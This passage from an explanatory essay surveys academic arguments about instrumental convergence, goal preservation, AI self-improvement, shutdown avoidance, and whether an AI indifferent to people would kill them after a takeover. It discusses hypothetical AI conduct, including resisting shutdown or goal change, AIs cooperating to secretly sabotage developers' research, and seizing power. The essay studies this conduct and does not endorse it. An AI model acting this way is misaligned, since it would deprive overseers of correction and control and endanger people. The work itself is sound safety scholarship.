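He allowed for exceptions to goal protection. A system short of memory might delete parts of its goals that it never expected to use. A system facing an enemy might adopt a desire for revenge, even if taking revenge would set back its other goals, and reveal that desire to make its threats believable. A system might also have a peculiar goal that refers to itself, such as wanting its stored goal to have the value zero, which it would achieve by overwriting the stored goal.

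### The argument from sure losses

Omohundro (2007), in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, claimed that self-improvement makes systems converge on one design, the expected-utility maximiser described in the mathematician John von Neumann's work on economics. He argued that any other kind of agent can lose resources and get nothing in return.

Omohundro gives the example of an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. Suppose it is in Memphis and will pay $10 for each move to a city it prefers. It goes to Chicago, then to New York, then back to Memphis, and has spent $30 to end up where it started. Competitors would exploit a weakness like this, which pushes people and companies towards consistency. Omohundro thought a self-improving AI would go further and look for every such weakness in itself, including those nobody had yet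 exploited.

The link with expected utility is a theorem that von Neumann proved with the economist Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns preferences that meet four conditions:

- Completeness: given any two options, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble that might give it A to an otherwise identical gamble that might give it B.
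- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is better than B, and some other gamble between them is worse.

An agent that meets all four conditions acts as if it were maximising expected utility. If each paperclip is worth one unit of utility to it, the agent will prefer a 60 per cent chance of 1,000 paperclips, and otherwise none, to a certain 500, because the gamble has an expected utility of 600.

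Philosophers have since found serious gaps in this argument. The theorem does not mention losses, so each condition needs a separate argument that violating it would lead to them. Completeness is the hardest condition to defend. Someone may have no preference between a career in law and one in music, and still have none if the law career paid an extra $100 a year. That person is not indifferent between the two, because an indifferent person would then choose law.

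Such a person could swap the better-paid law job for the music job, then swap the music job for the law job without the extra $100, and end up worse off. But they can easily avoid this by never accepting anything worse than an option they have already turned down. Having given up the better-paid law job, they would keep the music job. This never requires them to act against a preference, so an agent that can foresee the trades on offer can have incomplete preferences without suffering a sure loss. This also weakens the most careful sure-loss arguments for the other conditions, because they assume completeness. There is no sure-loss argument for continuity. An agent that violates it might pay a penny to avoid even a tiny risk of a particular disaster, but it would not be certain to lose by doing so.

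An advanced AI also probably wouldn't think complete consistency worth the trouble. Circular preferences can be exploited only by somebody who knows about them and can offer the right trades, and consistent preferences don't protect against fraud or threats. Company boards that decide by majority vote can have circular preferences like the traveller's, yet companies survive. Full consistency also takes a lot of computation, and it can conflict with goal preservation. An agent with circular preferences must leave one of them out to build a consistent successor, which might then pay for a trade that its maker would consider a change for the worse.

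Even if the argument worked, we could predict very little from its conclusion. Any behaviour maximises some utility function, such as one that assigns a point to each action the agent takes. To predict that a system will disregard people, we need to know what it values, which we cannot learn from the theorem.

A weaker claim is still defensible. Designers, competitors and the system itself will probably remove inconsistencies that hurt performance in practice, so advanced systems may resemble expected-utility maximisers in the situations they meet most often. A system can have reason to preserve its goals without even this resemblance. It only has to aim for future results and predict that changing its goals would make those results less likely. A system that aims only to finish its current task would have little reason to preserve its goals beyond that task.

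### Why a misaligned AI might not want to improve itself

A system that aims to preserve its goals may avoid improving itself at all. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib argues that a more capable AI threatens the AI that creates it for the same reasons it threatens people. The new AI might have different goals from its creator, and it would be better at achieving them.

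Copying the goal into the successor is difficult. Salib imagines an AI whose developers rewarded it for making paperclips, but which learned to value bending metal into their shape. It trains a more capable successor with the same reward. The successor discovers that casting paperclips in moulds is more efficient, and comes to value casting. The developers would consider this an improvement, but to the first AI the successor would be a powerful rival using up metal that it wanted to bend. The first AI's actual values are scattered across billions of numbers inside it, so it cannot simply copy its goal across unless it can interpret them.

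Exact copies of the AI would have the same goals but might still compete with each other. If the AI values metal that it bends itself, each copy will want to do its own bending, and they will compete for the supply of metal. An AI that retrained itself instead of building a separate successor would run the same risk of changing its goals. It also couldn't safely try a change and undo it later because, as Salib points out, the altered system would want to keep its new goals. To stop just before its goals changed, the AI would probably have to understand its own workings well enough to predict the change.

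Whether a system holds back depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger of doing so, and aligning a successor with its own goals. Salib expects recognition of the danger to come first, because most people can understand it but very few can advance AI research. He expects alignment to come last, because it means building a system that is capable and also has the right goals. An AI that gained the abilities in this order could improve itself but would choose to wait. He therefore predicts that progress will pause at roughly human level, at least if the decision is left to the AIs, which would give people a chance to solve alignment first.

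If an AI gained these abilities in a different order, the pause would be shorter or would not happen. An AI that learned to align its successors before it could improve itself would have no reason to wait. But Salib argues that this order is likely only if alignment is easier than advancing AI. In that case, people, who can already advance AI, should soon be able to solve alignment too.

### When that restraint would fail

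Salib's argument concerns an AI that decides for itself whether to build a successor. Developers can make that decision instead, and he accepts that they could push AI beyond human level without any self-improving system. They could also use AI tools that have no awareness of goals and so no reason to refuse. He calls this a serious danger, but it falls outside his argument. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* notes that AI already plays a growing part in the research that produces future AI, and a system that is instructed to help with this research does not have to want a successor.

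A cautious AI also has less to gain by refusing if its developers intend to replace it anyway, because refusing will not preserve its goals. From its point of view, a successor that shares some of those goals would be better than one designed entirely by someone else, so the AI would have a reason to join the research and influence the result.

Some improvements carry less risk for the AI than others. Salib accepts that running the same system on faster hardware would be a relatively safe form of self-improvement, although he thinks very high speed might change its priorities. He adds that the AI might need to build a chip factory, which people would have a good chance of noticing. They would be less likely to notice the upgrade if they had already built the factory and were supplying the chips. Greater speed alone would shorten the time people had to respond.

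Restraint would also have to be common among AI systems. If most refused to improve themselves but a few didn't care whether their successors shared their goals, those few would improve themselves anyway. Salib thinks AIs might prevent this by cooperating, which they might find easier than people do. There might be few of them at first, some might be exact copies, and they might be able to prove their intentions by showing one another their code. He concedes that this cooperation could break down as people built more systems, but suggests that the AIs might stop people from building them by corrupting data, adding bugs to code or damaging hardware. AI systems would then be secretly sabotaging developers' work, even though none of them had improved itself.

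## Why systems with different goals would seek the same means

Salib's cautious AIs would sabotage research to protect their goals, whether those goals were bending metal or curing diseases. Bostrom's thesis of instrumental convergence extends this reasoning to other means. He called an instrumental goal convergent if achieving it would help an agent achieve its final goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". He inferred that many intelligent agents would probably pursue such goals. If he was right, we could predict some of a superintelligent system's behaviour without knowing its final goal.

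Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, compare this to playing chess against a program far better than you. You can confidently predict that it will win, even though you can't predict its next move.

### The goals on Bostrom's list

Bostrom's 2012 paper lists five convergent goals:

- Self-preservation. Like Omohundro's chess machine, almost any agent has to keep running to get what it wants.
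- Keeping its present final goals. This is why the paperclip maximiser would resist coming to want something else.
- Cognitive enhancement. An agent that reasons better and knows more will choose better plans, whatever the plans are for.
- Better technology. New machines and techniques let an agent get more of what it wants from the same materials, or reach places it couldn't reach before.
- Resources. An agent can turn matter and energy into computers, space probes, defences or almost anything else its goal requires.

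Later writers often group these means under the heading of power. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney observes that an agent has some power to pursue its goals while it is alive and none once it is dead, and that resources, information and greater intelligence all add to that power.

Goal preservation fits this heading less well and is more controversial. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a paper by three philosophers, argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Even if this is right, an agent that judges every option by its present goals will resist changing them.

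### A counting example

Suppose an agent has two actions. One lets it choose among three outcomes, A, B and C, and the other shuts it down. We know nothing about what the agent wants, so we assign each of the four outcomes an independent random utility between 0 and 1.

The agent will choose shutdown only if shutdown has the highest of the four utilities. Each outcome is equally likely to have the highest, so a quarter of such agents choose shutdown and three quarters avoid it. Those that avoid it do so because they can get what they want only by staying on, even though we did not give any of them a desire to survive.

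If staying on keeps *n* outcomes open instead of three, the share that avoids shutdown is *n*/(*n* + 1). With ten outcomes it is about 91 per cent, and with 99 it is 99 per cent. Resistance to shutdown therefore seems to become almost universal in a more complicated world, where an agent that stays on can do more.

### The theorems of Turner and colleagues

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned this kind of counting into a mathematical theory. They used the Markov decision process, a standard model from reinforcement learning. The agent is always in one of a finite number of states, and its action, sometimes together with chance, determines which state comes next. A reward function gives every state a number. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count compared with immediate ones. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing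 actions that earns the highest possible total discounted reward.

They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. To find the power of a state *s*, they take the best score the agent could get from there under each reward function *R*, and average over the reward functions:

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*\* is the highest total reward the agent can get starting from *s*, and E means the average. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for being in *s*, because the agent can't control it. The fraction at the front converts the total into an average per step, which keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

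In the counting example, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, because an agent stuck there gets one random number between 0 and 1. An agent that can choose between two states to stay in gets the higher of two random numbers, which averages 2/3. With three states, the average is 3/4. Staying on therefore gives the agent more power than shutting down.

The theorems don't depend on rewards being independent or uniform. Suppose an agent values shutdown at 9, A at 5, B at 2 and C at 1, so it prefers shutdown. The same four numbers can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the 9 in six of them, and the agent avoids shutdown in the other 18. Any four different numbers give the same split. Turner and colleagues say a claim holds for "most" reward functions if, whichever one we start with, at least as many of its rearrangements support the claim as contradict it.

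Some of Turner and colleagues' results hold at any discount rate. Suppose that, after we relabel some states, one state offers every option that another does, and perhaps more. The first state then has at least as much power for most reward functions. Under slightly stricter conditions, an action that keeps the larger set of options open also tends to be optimal. But the smaller set must exactly match part of the larger one, and they admit that few environments are so symmetrical.

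Their main theorem applies to many more environments, but only to perfectly patient agents, which maximise their average reward over an endless future, so rewards along the way don't count. Such an agent tends to end up in the larger of two similar sets of long-run outcomes. So if the agent could settle permanently in any of three or more states, then for each of those states, most reward functions will favour ending up somewhere else. Shutdown is a state the agent can't leave, so most perfectly patient agents will avoid it altogether.

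Turner and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Pac-Man that keeps the maze and the ghosts but replaces the scoring system with an arbitrary reward function. Under most reward functions, the player still does best by not running straight into a ghost, because a living player can reach thousands of long-run outcomes, while a dead one is stuck on the "game over" screen.

An agent with a discount factor of zero cares only about the next state, so it has no reason to keep later options open. The theorem about shutdown therefore gives us little reason to worry about a system whose only goal is to answer the current question.

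Gaining power isn't always the best move, even for a patient agent. In one of the paper's examples, one move leads to a power of 3/4 and another to 2/3, yet the second is optimal for two thirds of random reward functions. For those reward functions, the more powerful position is a detour, much as a motorway junction is for a driver heading to the next village.

The theorems also concern optimal policies, and a real system in a complicated environment will rarely have one. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy would have you buy the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say you have the power to win the lottery. They sketch a definition of power that counts only what an agent knows how to do. They still expect their main conclusions to carry over to real systems, because researchers are trying to bring learned policies closer to the optimum.

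They acknowledge that their theorems do not prove that superintelligent systems will seek power, and that the step from avoiding shutdown to accumulating resources at other agents' expense is a conjecture.

### Thorstad's Dreamland

Thorstad objects that counting can be made to support the opposite conclusion. He replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a network of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave. In each state, the agent might do something like count sheep.

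Suppose Dreamland has 300 states, and we give each one a random utility as before. The agent will stay out only if A, B or C has the highest utility of all 303 outcomes, which happens about 1 per cent of the time. In the other 99 per cent of cases, the agent chooses to enter Dreamland and remains there, doing no harm.

If we accept this result, developers can easily remove the danger just by telling their systems about Dreamland. If we reject it, that is probably because we think a sophisticated agent would see little difference between the sheep-counting states and would value them all about equally. Thorstad finds this reply appealing, but it undermines the original argument, because if 300 states can count as one, we can't predict what an agent will do from the number of states it can reach.

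The example shows that the result depends on our assumptions about which outcomes the agent treats as different, even when its options stay the same. If all the states in Dreamland have the same utility, the share of agents that enter falls from 99 to 25 per cent. If A, B and C also share a single utility, the share rises to 50 per cent.

We can save part of the counting argument by assuming that the agent cares about the outside world. To a paperclip maximiser, all 300 dream states are as bad as shutdown, because it can't make paperclips in any of them. Outside Dreamland, its actions could lead to anything from no paperclips to trillions. It would avoid both shutdown and Dreamland, and so would an agent that wanted to cure cancer or win elections. The assumption is plausible for systems people would pay for, but it means we are no longer reasoning about an agent whose goals are completely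 unknown.

Thorstad also questions whether we can learn anything about an agent by rearranging its values. He imagines choosing whether to help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and values these options at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Of the 24 ways to rearrange those numbers, 18 would make him prefer one of the crimes. That is three quarters, as in the shutdown example, but this doesn't show that he only narrowly escaped becoming a criminal, because his upbringing and capacity for moral learning made most of those arrangements very unlikely.

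Training an AI system is less dependable than raising a child, but the resulting goals aren't random. Turner and colleagues accept that some arrangements are more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward. Their theorems describe what to expect if we can infer nothing about a system's goals from its training. How far real training departs from that assumption is an empirical question that we can't answer by counting arrangements.

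### A theorem that does not rely on random goals

Benson-Tilsen and Soares avoid most of these difficulties with a different approach. They divide the universe into regions and give the agent a utility function that adds up how much it values the state of each. The agent can spend resources in one region and collect them in another. They then ask what the agent will do in a region whose state it doesn't care about.

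They first show that if the agent can collect resources from the region without any lasting cost, at least one of its best strategies includes doing so. If those resources would also let it achieve more elsewhere, all of its best strategies include taking something from the region.

Another theorem covers an agent that cares a little about the region. Suppose the agent can achieve 100 units of utility elsewhere without the region's resources and 130 with them. If the difference between the best and worst possible states of the region is worth 20 units to the agent, it will still take the resources, because the gain of 30 is larger. If that difference is worth 50 units, the theorem doesn't apply, and the agent might leave the region alone. The first case resembles Thorstad's point about rapid swamping, in which a system's other goals outweigh a real concern for people.

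They illustrate this with a toy universe in which each region is a row of ones and zeros. The agent wants as many ones as possible in the regions it cares about. It can destroy a digit to gain a unit of energy, or spend a unit of energy to turn a zero into a one. As long as there are enough zeros elsewhere to work on, the agent destroys all the digits in a region it is indifferent to, except perhaps one. In a region it cares about, it converts or destroys zeros until at most one is left.

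These results do not depend on how likely various goals are, but they require an agent that maximises utility perfectly and knows the consequences of everything it does. The agent also stands outside the world it acts on, so the model can represent its survival only crudely. Most of the conclusion is already contained in the premise that the agent can collect resources while using up few of its own. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that the theorems will seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's reasoning obvious. The theorems are still useful because they make clear that anyone who expects an indifferent agent to leave a region alone has to show that taking its resources would use up more than the agent would gain. The next section considers whether that is true of the region where people live.

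### When one option gives more power than another

Tarsney looks for a definition of power that covers more situations than these models do. He works with lotteries, meaning sets of probabilities for the final outcomes, such as a 60 per cent chance of A and a 40 per cent chance of B. An agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries. His "random agent" maximises expected utility and isn't indifferent between all outcomes. Beyond that, he assumes only that any pattern of preferences is possible and that every outcome is equally likely to be the one the agent wants.

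He distinguishes three strengths of convergence. Suppose a random agent must choose between two options, one of which gives it more power. Power is weakly convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose that option as the other, strictly convergent if it is more likely to, and absolutely convergent if it is certain to. Which of these holds depends on what "a wider range" means.

| Sense of "more power" | What the more powerful option offers | Strength of convergence |
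|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | every lottery the other option offers, and some more | strict |
| Interiority | a range that extends beyond the other's in every direction | absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | the other's lotteries with the outcomes relabelled, and some more | weak |
| Permuted interiority | a range that extends beyond a relabelled copy of the other's in every direction | strict |

Agents with different goals have reason to prefer a larger set of options that includes all of a smaller one. They lose nothing by choosing it, and they might want one of the extras. Tarsney argues that survival usually gives an agent more power in this sense, because a living agent could get roughly the same result as a dead one by doing nothing. Free information does too, because the agent can always ignore it. The result about information is known as Good's theorem, after I. J. Good, who also proposed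 the intelligence explosion.

Suppose an agent could raise the chance of whichever outcome it liked best to 40 per cent, and with more money could raise it to 50 per cent. The money would then help the agent whatever it wanted. The agent would even accept some risk of a bad outcome to get the money, provided the risk was small enough.

Relabelling outcomes weakens the result. In Tarsney's example, the first option is a lottery with a 1/2 chance of A and a 1/3 chance of B. The second option is a choice between two lotteries, one with a 1/3 chance of A and a 1/2 chance of B, the other with a 1/6 chance of A and a 2/3 chance of B. Every lottery has a 1/6 chance of C. The second option gives more power in the permuted sense, because swapping A and B in the first option's lottery produces one of the second option's lotteries. But an agent that prefers A to B will take the first option and an agent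 that prefers B to A will take the second, so a random agent is equally likely to take either.

Tarsney's results for plain inclusion and interiority are the most secure of these, because their proofs don't treat rearranged preferences as equally likely. Dreamland therefore poses no problem for them. Neither Dreamland nor the outside world includes everything the other offers, so the results don't favour either one. But the results rarely apply because, as Tarsney concedes, almost every real choice closes off some possibilities.

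He also proves that no definition of power can rank every pair of options and still predict what a random agent is likely to choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The other option lets it choose one outcome to have a 1/4 chance, while each of the rest has a 1/12 chance.

An agent that is happy with nine of the ten outcomes and hates the other will choose to rule that one out. This guarantees it a good result, while picking a favourite would leave a 1/12 chance of the outcome it hates. An agent that wants only one of the ten will prefer to pick a favourite, since this gives it a 1/4 chance of success instead of 1/9. Neither option gives more power in a sense that would appeal to both agents. To predict which one a system will choose, we would have to know how many of the outcomes it would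 be happy with.

This problem largely disappears if an agent could get absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Both agents would want it because no other position could be better for either of them. Near-absolute power would be almost as attractive. Tarsney concludes that convergence is more informative about systems with a good chance of gaining such power than about systems in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people have rivals and seeking power is risky. The thesis is therefore most informative about the kind of system that people worried about takeover have in mind, and it leaves much of a weaker system's behaviour open.

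Even then, one agent can gain power without another losing it. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each willing to accept any topping another suggests. Each has absolute power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's. He thinks gaining power becomes at least partly competitive when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, but he leaves the details to future work. Turner and colleagues say they don't yet formally understand when an agent that seeks power will take it from others.

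### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad argues that discussions of instrumental convergence often run together three claims:

- Goal Realization: some things would help to achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would probably pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose power in an existential catastrophe.

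Bostrom states the first claim in his definition and infers the second from it, but a forecast of disaster needs the third. Thorstad points out that money would help with many of his goals, and he hopes to receive his salary every month, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Most people pursue money and influence in this limited way, and very few want to rule the world.

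He also thinks the shutdown theorems support a different part of the argument. If an AI were already trying to disempower humanity, a tendency to avoid shutdown would help explain why we couldn't simply turn it off, but not why it would try in the first place. An agent that wanted to save the whales would seek power in Turner and colleagues' sense, since it would want to be in a better position to save them.

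Thorstad is right that the third claim doesn't follow from the first. But his reasons for not robbing the bank are moral, and an indifferent agent wouldn't share them. It would hold back only if the robbery was likely to fail or to do it more harm than good. His objection is therefore a much better reason to doubt that developers will build an indifferent agent than to expect restraint from one if they do.

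Tarsney thinks the first claim can matter even if training usually works. If agents tend to seek power by default, developers would have to be very confident that they had trained this tendency out of a system before releasing it. He thinks even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power is more than enough to worry about. But he doesn't claim that the goals of real systems will be anything like random, and he is unsure how hard it will be to align these systems.

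In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow accepts random goals for the sake of argument and asks how much follows from them. He finds that such agents do have some biases, including towards keeping their desires and towards choices that leave less to chance. The second bias appears even in simple cases. Suppose an agent can have A for certain, B for certain, or a coin toss between C and D, and we draw all four utilities at random as before. It will choose the coin toss only about 29 per cent of the time, rather than a third, because the value of the toss is the average of two random numbers, which tends to be middling and so is less often the best of the three.

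Keeping options open may conflict with making results predictable. In an online discussion of the paper, Gallow explained that an early action leading to more choices is more attractive because it is part of more possible plans, but less attractive because its results are harder to predict. He said he had no idea which effect would be stronger in a given case. Thorstad reports that Gallow also argued that disempowering people might close off options, since it could leave the agent with fewer others to interact with.

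Some readers complained that Gallow's models contained no actions resembling those on Bostrom's list. Gallow answered that he was trying to prove things about every decision an agent could face, not to describe a particular one. His results are weak because they are so general. Acquiring resources is useful because of facts about our world, such as the many things people can make from steel and electricity, and an analysis of every conceivable decision leaves those facts out. Gallow has shown that rationality and random goals alone don't lead to power-seeking. Someone who adds ordinary facts about energy and matter can still reach a stronger conclusion, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares do.

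Gallow also warns against defining power so that the thesis becomes trivial. If power just means being able to pursue your ends effectively and without giving anything up, then it is useful by definition. Tarsney replies that his results are elementary but still informative, because they cover specific things such as survival and information and show that agents may take risks to get them.

A related difficulty, which Sharadin raises in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, is that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. Sharadin argues that neither of the two main kinds of account in philosophy supports a dangerous form of convergence. One kind says that an action promotes a goal by making it more probable, and the other appeals to how well the action fits the goal. The problem with the first kind is that even a tiny increase in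 probability counts as promotion. If an agent is already 99.99 per cent certain to make its thousand paperclips, a second factory would make success slightly more probable, but it would be strange to predict on that basis alone that the agent will build one.

A defender of convergence can avoid the word by comparing the agent's options directly, as Tarsney does. The agent then builds the factory if doing so has higher expected utility than the alternatives. This answers the conceptual objection, but only for agents that choose by comparing expected utilities.

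### Systems that do not behave like maximisers

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace doubts that the AI systems people build will choose in this way. A true maximiser takes any opportunity, however strange, that would serve its goal. But calculating the best option in every situation is impossible in practice, so Grace calls all real goal-directed systems "pseudo-agents". They range from a thermostat to a system that keeps a room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, paying for research and building a mining empire.

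Many useful systems could be near the thermostat end of this range. Grace imagines a household robot that follows a huge number of simple rules, such as moving north when it is in the hallway. It would reliably tidy the house, but it wouldn't search for new ways to do so, and nothing in its design would push it to become more consistent. Another system might behave like someone trying to make Walmart profitable. It would study the market and plan strategy, but it wouldn't invent a technology for controlling customers' brains, because people in that role don't do that.

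Grace also questions whether customers would want anything closer to a maximiser. Employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. If maximisers tend to cause harm whenever their goals are slightly wrong, customers have a selfish as well as a moral reason to avoid them. She expects customers to settle for systems that achieve much of what they want without too many side effects, though she admits customers might ignore harm to other people.

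Benson-Tilsen and Soares had already addressed systems that only approximate a maximiser. They argue that if a perfect maximiser would strip a region of its resources, a powerful enough approximation probably would too, provided it could work out how. This is convincing for a system that searches widely for effective plans, but it doesn't apply to Grace's household robot, which never looks for such plans.

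A better reply is that people have strong reasons to build systems that do search. Grace notes that a goal-directed system saves its owner the work of deciding how to reach an objective. In one of the futures she described in 2022, demand was mostly for systems such as GPT and DALL-E, which turned an input into text or a picture without pursuing a goal. But in 2025, Tarsney described "language agents", in which a language model plans how to achieve a user's objective and other software carries out the plan. Such a system can still have firm limits on which plans it will consider, so this doesn't refute Grace. But developers are no longer avoiding goal-directed systems altogether, so her argument now depends on those limits holding as the systems become more capable.

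Grace also argues that even a perfect maximiser might not find it worthwhile to take over the universe. She would like some good romance, and taking over the universe might help if it took no effort, but it would take far more effort than other ways of finding a partner. Similarly, killing everyone might never be the best strategy for an AI trying to increase Amazon's market share. Companies already pursue goals that differ from ours and seek money and influence, and people have mostly kept the resulting problems under control. Grace accepts that a superhuman AI could take over more easily than she could, but asks whether it would be easy enough to be worth attempting.

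Suppose a takeover would guarantee that an agent achieved its goal, while a failed attempt would ruin its chances. If the agent has a 90 per cent chance of success by ordinary means, it should attempt a takeover only if the attempt is more than 90 per cent likely to work. If ordinary means give it a 1 per cent chance, even a 2 per cent chance of taking over would justify the attempt. An agent with modest goals, which it can probably achieve by ordinary means, therefore has little reason to seize power unless it is almost sure to succeed. A system that wants as many paperclips as possible has much more reason to try, because without a takeover it would get only a tiny fraction of what it could have.

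## Whether an indifferent AI would harm people or spare them

An AI that had completed a takeover would no longer have to consider whether attempting one was worth the risk. If it was indifferent to people, their survival would depend on what it could get from Earth and what resources it would have to use to get it.

### How indifference could kill people

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares gives several reasons to expect that an AI truly indifferent to people and all other sentient life would kill everyone.

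An indifferent AI could use the energy and matter that keep people alive. Living things store energy, which the AI could release by burning them. Soares recalls, without having checked the figure for years, that burning a square metre of the living world yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. He argues that the vastly larger supply of energy elsewhere in the solar system wouldn't lead an indifferent AI to spare Earth, because it will harvest both as long as each yields more energy than it takes to collect.

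The AI could also kill people indirectly. If it tried to collect as much energy as possible, it might build a Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of collectors around the Sun. Unless it left a gap for Earth, the planet would go dark and freeze.

By-products of industry might kill people much sooner. Factories, power plants and computers give off heat and waste. An AI that expanded them as fast as it could would have no reason to keep the air, the oceans or the temperature within the limits people can survive. A review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book in The Listener mentions a superintelligence that boils the oceans dry by using them as coolant. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who disputes much of Soares's essay in the discussion below it, considers by-products a more important and more plausible danger than a Dyson sphere.

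Soares also argues that people who had built one superintelligence could build another. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Instrumental Convergence*, a page on their book's website, that a rival might destroy the first AI or force it to share the universe's resources. Soares thinks it would be easier for the AI to kill people than to watch them closely enough to stop them from building a rival.

Fear of a rival gives an AI much less reason to harm people once it holds effectively all power, because it would control the chips and electricity that a rival would need. Christiano estimates that even a moderately advanced civilisation could reduce the chance of serious trouble from humanity to less than one in a billion by using less than a trillionth of its resources. Another commenter adds that several superintelligent guards for every living person would need little energy compared with what that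 person's body uses. Fear of a rival is a better reason for an AI that is still fighting for control, since it may be in a hurry and have no reliable way to guard anyone.

The other routes don't depend on people being a threat. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that if AIs don't care about us and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect." Christiano accepts that this could happen.

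Predicting extinction still takes a stronger argument than predicting mass death. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that people live in many places and circumstances, and that some might adapt even to an unprecedented disaster. Anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why no one would survive. A frozen planet would explain that, but a badly polluted one might leave survivors.

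### What it would cost to spare people

The Sun's light spreads out evenly in all directions. By the time it reaches Earth, it covers a sphere with a radius *d* of about 1.5 × 10<sup>11</sup> metres, the distance from Earth to the Sun. Earth blocks a disc with a radius *r* of about 6.4 × 10<sup>6</sup> metres. The share of sunlight that Earth intercepts is the area of the disc divided by the area of the sphere:

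π*r*² / 4π*d*² = *r*² / 4*d*² ≈ 4.5 × 10<sup>−10</sup>

An AI that left a gap in its Dyson sphere for Earth would give up about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of its energy. It could keep people alive with much less energy than that. In a 2024 essay, Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts. That is roughly one part in 200,000 of the sunlight reaching Earth, although growing food in the ordinary way takes far more.

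The AI might lose more from delay than from the lost sunlight. As the universe expands, distant galaxies pass permanently out of reach, so an AI that starts later can reach fewer of them. Christiano guesses that keeping Earth habitable would delay the AI by closer to a month than a year. He puts the total gain from killing people at between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion of the AI's eventual resources. If the reachable resources shrank evenly to nothing over ten billion years, a month's delay would lose about one part in 120 billion of them.

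AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt compares several ways of sparing people in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He thinks preserving Earth would probably use less than a billionth of the AI's resources. Letting industry ruin the planet while keeping people in shelters would use fewer. Scanning people's brains and running them as software would use the least, and might take about a trillionth. Many people would not regard this as survival, and Greenblatt counts it as death if the person would object to it on reflection.

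### Christiano's reply

An AI that gave people exactly zero weight would kill them to save a trillionth of its resources. But Christiano argues that because sparing people would take so little of those resources, even a tiny preference about people would outweigh whatever the AI would gain by killing them. The important question is therefore whether it would have such a preference, and he complains that Soares's essay barely discusses this.

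A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. Christiano thinks most human societies would willingly spend far more than that on many goals, such as helping aliens, treating fictional characters well, or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He expects an AI's preferences to be messy too, since they would come from a messy training process. The AI might well care slightly about the civilisation that created it, and he knows of no plausible account of AI psychology that would make us confident it wouldn't.

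The AI might also spare people because somebody else cared about them. It might expect to meet aliens who would trade for living humans, or suspect that its victory was simulated by someone who meant to reward it for treating people kindly. Soares finds such reasons relatively implausible, but he doesn't confidently rule out humanity ending up on a spare asteroid or in an alien zoo. In either case, humanity would be disempowered but not extinct.

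Christiano still puts the chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths at about 50 per cent. An AI with a slight preference about people might prefer that they die, or it might have a particular use for Earth, such as turning it into a giant data centre. It might be so impatient that even a month's delay mattered to it. A weak AI might kill many people to make sure it won. The danger he considers most likely is war between powerful AI systems, in which one side could lose most of what it was fighting for if it delayed by a few days.

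Soares replied that his essay was about what a completely indifferent AI would do, not whether an AI would be completely indifferent. He does believe it would be, because he thinks making an AI care even slightly, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. Much of their dispute is therefore about the AI's psychology. Christiano could accept everything Soares says about Dyson spheres and still expect many takeovers to leave people alive.

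### Why a small share of a fortune may still be too much

In a 2024 essay, Yudkowsky replies to people who say that superintelligences will leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. He compares the share of the Sun's light that falls on Earth to $77.18 out of the French businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune. The two shares are the same size, but Arnault will not send you $77 merely because he can afford it.

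Commenters objected that Arnault does give money away. One put his donations at around $100 million, more than a million times the sum in the example. Others replied that he gives to causes he has chosen, which don't include you. Yudkowsky later explained that he had intended only a narrow comparison. Arnault could spend $77 on an expensive biscuit if he wanted to, but his wanting it would explain the purchase far better than his wealth would.

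This is a good reply to the argument from the size of the solar system, but it doesn't address Christiano's view that the AI might want people to live.

Yudkowsky also considers an AI with modest needs, which would take a few gigawatts and stop. He says that if OpenAI built a system that escaped into the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. Commercial pressure would lead companies to keep building systems until one wanted more. This argument explains why ambitious systems would exist, but it is less relevant after a takeover, because a modest AI in control, though unlikely, could prevent anyone from building a successor.

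### Whether slight caring means paying small costs

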